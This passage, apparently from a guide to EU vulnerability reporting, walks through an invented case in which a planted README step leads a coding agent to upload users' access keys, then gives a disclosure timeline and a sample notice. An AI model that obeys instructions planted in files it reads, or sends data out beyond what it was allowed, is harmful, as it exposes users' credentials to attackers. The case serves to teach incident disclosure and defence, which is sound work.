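The Act also lets anyone, with or without a duty to report, voluntarily notify a response team or ENISA of vulnerabilities, incidents, near misses and cyber threats that could affect a product's risk. A planted README can be reported as a cyber threat without anyone having to decide whether it is a vulnerability or whose product is at fault. Reporting does not increase the reporter's liability. The portal did not accept voluntary reports when it opened in September, but ENISA planned to add them in a later phase.

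### A planted line, from discovery to publication

In this invented case, Tidemark is a chart library maintained by one volunteer, and Fennel is a commercial coding agent sold in the EU. Fennel's vendor, which is a CNA, promises in the manual that the agent will ask before it sends files outside the project, but the harness checks only downloads.

On 30 March, a stranger sends Tidemark a batch of spelling corrections that also adds a "sync your settings" step to the README. The step uploads a folder that often contains access keys. The maintainer accepts the whole batch.

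| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 April, 09:00 | A developer reads Fennel's log and finds that it uploaded her settings folder the day before. She replaces her keys, then saves the log, the README and its revision. |
| 13 April, 13:00 | She finishes 20 trials on a spare machine with fake keys. Fennel uploads them in 17. |
| 13 April, 14:00 | She reports privately to Tidemark's maintainer, the repository's host and Fennel's vendor. |
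| 13 April, 16:00 | The maintainer deletes the step, publishes a notice in its place and releases a new package so that the npm page changes too. The maintainer also requests a CVE ID. |
| 13 April, 18:00 | The host suspends the stranger's account, finds the same line in two other projects and tells their maintainers. |
| 14 April, by 14:00 | Fennel's vendor sends the EU early warning. It also tells users to switch on approval for every network command until it has a fix. |
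| 16 April, by 14:00 | The vendor sends the fuller notification. |
| 16 April | A CNA with a wide scope publishes a record for Tidemark that gives the dates 30 March to 13 April and the affected package versions. |
| 22 April | The vendor releases a harness that asks before uploads, and publishes its own CVE record with a link to Tidemark's. |
| 28 April | The vendor's final report is due, 14 days after it gave users a way to protect themselves. |

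The maintainer's notice could be this short:

> From 30 March to 13 April, our README contained a step that uploaded your settings folder to a server we do not control. An outsider added it. If you or an AI agent followed the README between those dates, replace every key in that folder. Then delete any line containing "sync your settings" from your CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files.

The developer's log starts the vendor's 24-hour period because it is evidence that an attacker took files from a real user. The 20 trials alone would not have started it, but they show the vendor that the upload is repeatable and happens on a machine with default permissions.

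By 14 April, the vendor has had to tell its users to change a setting, eight days before the fix. An attentive attacker could guess from this advice that uploads go unchecked. The vendor can limit this risk by describing the protective step without the reason for it, but it cannot keep everything private until 22 April, as it might have if nobody were exploiting the flaw.

The fix is simple to test because it is in the harness. The vendor only has to show that every upload command now triggers a request for approval, which ordinary software tests can do. If the vendor had retrained the model instead, it would have needed hundreds of clean runs, and a reworded line in the documentation might still have misled the agent.

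The CNA could also have refused Tidemark's record, since rule 4.1.8 leaves that to its discretion. The notice in the README would then have been the only public warning for people who ran the step by hand, because Fennel's record would not have helped them. The maintainer should therefore publish the notice with the correction on 13 April, without waiting for the CNA's answer.
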